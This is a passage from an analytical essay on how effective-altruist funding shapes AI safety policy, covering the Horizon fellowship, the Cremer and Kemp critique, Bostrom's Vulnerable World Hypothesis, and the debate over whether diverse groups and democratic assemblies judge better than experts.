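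Heinrich's office answered that the senator makes the decisions and that senior staff supervise the fellow. This is a fair description of advice, but someone who helps to draft a bill can influence which options the senator sees. An episode at the RAND Corporation, a think-tank, is better evidence of agenda-setting. In April 2023, a year in which Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal. He said it had gone to about 40 congressional staff members, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final, but the staff had still seen a plan that the public could not criticise.

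The plan made little progress. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy. It had a section on safeguards but made headlines for its focus on innovation, according to Frazier's *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). If Horizon's fellows had captured those offices, they gained surprisingly little from it. Congress has not passed Blumenthal's licensing plan either.

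Export controls on advanced chips are a more promising example for the critics, since many effective altruists want to keep such chips from China. The Washington Examiner found two fellows who had worked on export controls and then received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow helped shape it. National security hawks also favour these controls, so Banks may have backed them without the fellow's influence.

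Horizon had by then placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and some fellows had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile written for donors, reports that everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. In July 2026 Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* was advertising places for 2027 and a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni. A programme like this can affect for decades who advises the government, even if nobody can trace a law to it.

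### How effective altruists received "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by releasing their paper. They had written 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected disagreement. Many reviewers helped generously, but others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that criticising central figures would mean losing grants from donors such as Open Philanthropy.

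Cremer and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified, and they described no threat from any donor. Their account also gives only one side of a series of private conversations. But a donor can discourage criticism without meaning to. If most of a field's money comes from one donor, a cautious director may stop a paper that the donor would have welcomed.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that it was painful to hear what the critics had gone through, and offered to fund critical work on effective altruism and longtermism. His reply was gracious and useful to critics who needed money, but it also left them dependent on the goodwill of one of the people they wanted to criticise.

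Cremer and Kemp wanted effective altruists to break up the big funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, and give ordinary members some control over grants. They also asked for whistleblower protection, open funding decisions, and steady support for critics.

Effective altruists took up the last of these most readily, and in 2022 ran a contest with prizes for the best criticism of the movement. For a few months the field also had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund. It committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, and MacAskill advised both the fund and Longview. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse strengthened the argument for having many donors but left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

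Coefficient now directs more money from other donors and publishes many of its grants, which partly does what Cremer and Kemp wanted. It has not given members control over grants. Its new approval rules leave more of each decision to individual grantmakers, because its staff think they need to act quickly.

### Whether donors need a mandate

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary makes a broader case against this kind of giving, arguing that rich foundations decide what counts as good and shape civic life without answering to the public. Governments also exempt charities from tax, so the public gives up money that voters could have decided how to spend. In the 2026 talk, Crary adds that funding institutes at famous universities buys intellectual credibility and influence, and calls for keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education.

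Some political philosophers call power arbitrary when the people who hold it don't have to answer to those it affects. Even a kind master has this power over a servant. Similarly, a donor who never punishes a critic may still be able to close an institute by declining to renew its grant. This is why the fears Cremer and Kemp described would matter even if those fears were mistaken.

Defenders of philanthropy answer that a foundation cannot tax anyone, pass a law or send anyone to prison. They ask whether Bill Gates would act more democratically by giving a fortune to the US government than by spending it on climate advocacy. These are good replies to anyone who thinks all large gifts are illegitimate, but they are less convincing when the gift pays for people to work inside a legislature.

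They also worry that democratic control would deprive neglected causes of funding. Suppose 1,000 people share control of a $1 billion fund and 20 of them think AI safety is the best use of it. If the majority decides, AI safety may get nothing. If each person directs an equal share, it gets $20 million. The objection is therefore stronger against majority rule than against other ways of sharing control. But $20 million is still 98% less than the full $1 billion, and people who expect a catastrophe within a few years would find that very hard to accept.

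Another reply is that AI companies have far more money. By late 2023 Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, about thirteen times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. The companies also write many of their own rules. According to *Whose Safety?*, leading developers designed their safety frameworks internally rather than through democratic deliberation.

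The donors' ties to the companies weaken this reply. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, but a senator seeking a counterweight to the industry would want to know about both connections.

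### The turn to elections in 2026

For years the movement preferred to talk to experts and officials. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes this changing in early 2026. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February. In March, Soares spoke at a protest of at most a couple of hundred people that began outside Anthropic's San Francisco office.

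Campaign funding was much larger. By April, Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Anthropic, itself an AI company, announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. This made Anthropic one of the biggest donors to the campaign for regulating AI.

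Elections answer part of the charge, because voters can reject a candidate, whereas they had no say in who became a Horizon fellow. But a few rich donors still decide which candidates can afford to advertise, and a nonprofit like Public First Action does not have to name all its donors.

The movement also has to decide what to tell voters. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group put existential risk last among its worries about AI. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, wants advocates to take "side roads" through issues such as children's safety and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would eventually drop extinction risk and damage the experts' credibility. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the movement's concerns will be left out of legislation if it avoids ordinary politics.

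McCoy is probably right about how Congress works, but a coalition built on jobs and data centres would give its leaders a mandate only on those issues. Someone who votes for a candidate to stop a data centre has not agreed to emergency measures against superintelligence.

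## Emergency measures and the case for democratic control

### How fear of extinction could lead to emergency rule

A measure against one disaster can cause another. Climate scientists include this response risk in their assessments, but Cremer and Kemp think scholars of existential risk neglect it. One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time, the planet would warm abruptly because the spraying would no longer mask the underlying warming.

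In a crisis, governments often take emergency powers that bypass ordinary laws and oversight, supposedly to protect the country's institutions. Cremer and Kemp argue that rulers often use these powers to change the institutions instead, and that a threat of extinction could justify almost anything. They call this habit the "Stomp Reflex". The US Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed officials to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for each disaster's severity. But governments that handle disasters badly may also be more likely to use emergency powers.

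Cremer and Kemp's closest precedent is nuclear war. Because an attack could come without warning, the United States gave the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon boasted that he could kill seventy million people within 25 minutes by making a telephone call from his office. The threat also served to justify unprecedented military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but it weakened democratic control of the armed forces.

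This is a good precedent, partly because academic ideas contributed to it. Cremer and Kemp trace the changes largely to game theory and a school of foreign policy that developed alongside it. Scholars can therefore influence emergency rule without holding office.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Cremer and Kemp's main evidence that existential risk scholars could encourage emergency rule is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (good inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it.

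Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that makes at least:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000 people

If each of them destroyed a city, civilisation could not survive.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have varied motives, with a few wanting destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall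 in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

Bostrom sees two general remedies: extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. An AI system flags suspicious behaviour, and an officer reviews the recording and can send a drone or the police.

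He does not recommend building this. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. For the near term, he suggests much smaller steps, including background checks in some biology laboratories, better systems for whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines.

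But surveillance also appears in the paper's opening policy summary, which says that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before they exist. Bostrom considers building the system early and keeping it on standby, and admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

His defence is that the dangers of surveillance are well known, whereas few people have considered this argument for it. He adds that a system built in calm times could require several independent parties to approve its use, and might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic. The argument also supports surveillance only for stopping acts that almost everyone condemns. These are reasonable points about design, but a later government could remove the safeguards while continuing the surveillance.

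Cremer and Kemp say that Bostrom "argues for the need for" extreme surveillance, but they leave out his conditions. Futurism also left them out when it reported his presentation of the idea at a TED conference as an argument that mass government surveillance "will be necessary". Cremer and Kemp are therefore right to worry about what an aspiring autocrat could do with such a paper, whatever Bostrom intended.

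The economist Robin Hanson questioned the method in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Lawyers warn against changing the law to fit extreme cases, and Hanson thought the same warning might apply to unlikely catastrophes. He had also seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage.

Cremer and Kemp would rather ban some dangerous technologies than watch everyone who might misuse them. They point to a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. Enforcing a ban creates response risks too, but inspecting a limited number of laboratories or data centres threatens freedom much less than recording everyone's daily life.

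### The case for democratic control

Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to consider the field's policy proposals before a wider group of citizens approves them. A deliberative assembly is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp argue that everyone has a stake in the outcome, that large and varied groups judge better than a few experts, and that citizens would block extreme measures.

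The argument from shared stakes depends least on evidence. Existential risk scholars say they are protecting humanity, so they need a very good reason to leave most of humanity out of the decision. This holds even if the public judges no better than the experts. But an elected parliament also represents people who share the stakes, so the argument does not by itself show that an assembly is necessary.

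### Whether diverse groups judge better

Cremer and Kemp rely on a result by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page to show that democracy improves judgement. Their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), modelled people as simple search procedures. The possible solutions to a problem are arranged around a circle, each with a value. Each searcher has a short list of step sizes, checks the solutions that many places ahead, and moves whenever it finds a better one. When it gets stuck, the next searcher continues from the same place. The group stops when no searcher can improve on the solution.

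A circle of six options shows how this works. After F, the circle returns to A.

| Option | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 10 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose each searcher has two different steps from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and uses them in turn. A searcher with steps 1 and 2 that starts at C moves to D. From there it can see only E and F, which are both worse, so it stops with a value of 8. Averaging over all six starting points gives these scores:

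| Steps, in order | Average value reached alone |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | 9.33 |
| 2, 1 | 9.33 |
| 1, 3 | 9.00 |
| 2, 3 | 8.83 |
| 3, 1 | 8.00 |
| 3, 2 | 7.67 |

The two best searchers make a poor team. Both get stuck at D, so together they still average 9.33. Together, the two worst searchers always reach A. The one with steps 3 and 1 gets stuck only at E, where its partner can jump two places to A. The partner gets stuck only at F, where the first searcher can move one place to A.

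Hong and Page ran a larger simulation with 2,000 options and searchers that each had three different steps between 1 and 20. This gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible searchers. A team of ten chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best.

They also proved a theorem. It assumes that searchers never move to a worse option, that each sometimes fails to find the best one, and that whenever one gets stuck below the best option, another can find an improvement. One searcher has the highest average result, and copies of it working together do no better than one alone.

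In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate these assumptions. Thompson imagines six searchers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group containing all six, which by assumption always succeeds. After 10,000 rolls, the best fifty searchers will almost certainly all be copies of the best one, which sometimes fails. So the theorem shows that a group containing all six searchers beats copies of the best one, but no employer can hire fifty copies of one applicant. Thompson also found an error in the theorem, which holds only if no two options have the same value.

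Thompson reproduced the simulation but attributed the result to randomness rather than diversity. Groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But the score measures diversity poorly because it compares lists place by place. It treats the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though searchers with those steps get stuck at exactly the same options. Among the ten best searchers in Thompson's own run, three duplicated one another by using the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and two did the same with 4, 12 and 13.

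*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* calls this "expert homogeneity". Random groups tend to be more varied than expert groups when a problem has many false peaks and there are many ways to search. Variety therefore helps in the model, but Thompson is right that the model reveals little about hiring or government. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's work and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models cannot reliably show when.

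Research on real groups is mixed too. According to the review of earlier work in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more than ability when people estimate a quantity, and less when they solve hard technical problems. AI policy involves both kinds of task, such as estimating the danger and finding flaws in a safety method.

A bigger problem for Cremer and Kemp is that Hong and Page's searchers all agree about which option is better. Suppose one of the two worst searchers in the example values A at 10 and D at 8, while the other reverses those values. A and D are three places apart, and both searchers can take three steps, so one would keep moving the group from D to A and the other would keep moving it back, without end.

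The Hong-Page result gives some support for using varied research teams on factual questions, such as how an engineered disease might spread. But Cremer and Kemp themselves complain that people disagree about which futures are good, and the result cannot show that an assembly would find the right answer when its members want different futures. Voting can settle such a disagreement fairly, but that is a different argument for democracy.

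### Whether the public would restrain extreme measures

Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia, and they are surely right. They also point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended stronger action, including laws against ecocide.

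The evidence on AI also suggests that the public is cautious. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. More than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. These experts worked on AI in general, so the survey does not show that the public is more cautious than AI safety researchers.

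A survey records what people think before they have heard much evidence. The People's Panel on AI instead let 11 randomly selected people hear from experts and discuss what they had learned. The British campaign group Connected by Data convened the panel in late 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The panel recommended a global governing body for AI that would include citizens, and training to help workers adapt. However, 11 people cannot represent a country, and the panel had no formal power over the summit.

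The public can also be cautious about a technology without being cautious about emergency powers. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act when the public was frightened. Bostrom expects that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter would have strong public support. If he is right, voters would be a weak check at the moment Cremer and Kemp fear most. Courts, expiry dates for emergency laws and a protected opposition would then matter more than another vote.

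### Future people and expert vetoes

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that democracies do too little about rare disasters. Few voters have lived through one, and a politician who prevents one may get no credit. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and business. Many thought existing policies were inadequate, and several said governments tended to act only after a disaster. The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which began during that period, supported their view. But the sample was small and began with the researchers' own contacts, and it is better evidence about governments than about voters.

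Future people also have a stake in these decisions but cannot vote. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, Tyler John and William MacAskill propose government research institutions, assessments of how laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and legislative houses for future generations. A legislative house could have power over people now alive, depending on what the constitution let it block, while a research institution would only give advice.

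Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that concern for the distant future need not be at odds with democracy. They define institutional longtermism as the view that the expected long-term effects of institutions should often carry significant weight in judging them. They admit this seems to conflict with legitimacy, because many citizens have not agreed to longtermist priorities. But extinction also threatens people alive now, so measures against it may be easy to justify to them.

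Schmidt and Barrett also doubt the argument that high enough stakes make emergency powers legitimate, and warn that a permanent state of emergency could lead to totalitarian rule. They add that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, and that democracies tended to do better in one attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals. This correlation cannot show that democracy caused the better results, but it gives longtermists little reason to prefer dictatorship.

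In a skeptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari argue that institutions built for the far future would need to be permanent, hard to reverse, run by experts, protected from voters, and willing to put future people first. They imagine expert panels with binding authority and rules that only a 90% majority could change. In a parliament of 100 members, 11 could keep a rule that the other 89 wanted to repeal. Such a rule would also bind the future citizens it was meant to help. People in 2075 might know far more about AI and still be unable to change a safety rule from 2025.

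This is a strong objection to expert vetoes and entrenched rules, but not to every longtermist institution. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, a policy that an ordinary majority can repeal may still help future people. A government could also spend part of its budget on the long term and leave the rest to ordinary politics.

The two sides also disagree about expertise. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that even experts may be little better than anyone else at predicting the distant future, which would strengthen the case for consulting many people. Gregory and Maheshwari reply that an AI safety researcher still understands technical risks better than the average legislator. They are right, but this justifies letting researchers testify rather than giving them a veto.

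### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that technologists already make decisions that belong to the public. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have decided, without democratic deliberation, how much risk society must accept, and have used fear of China and of extinction to justify rapid military adoption of AI. They contrast this with the views of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk, and that putting technical experts in charge of the decision was a sign of autocracy.

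Like Gebru and Torres's accusation of evasion, this criticism fits AI companies better than it fits safety researchers who want to slow the technology down. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A technology with a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years would impose an average risk of about 1,000 deaths a year per million, ten times Starr's limit. Legislators who accepted both figures would have to prohibit it. Researchers would supply the estimate and legislators would make the decision, as Starr wanted.

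Parts of the movement now explicitly ask for public consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", so scientific agreement alone would not be enough to lift it. But the statement set no test for public buy-in, so a government could claim to have it after a favourable opinion poll, without a referendum or a vote in parliament.
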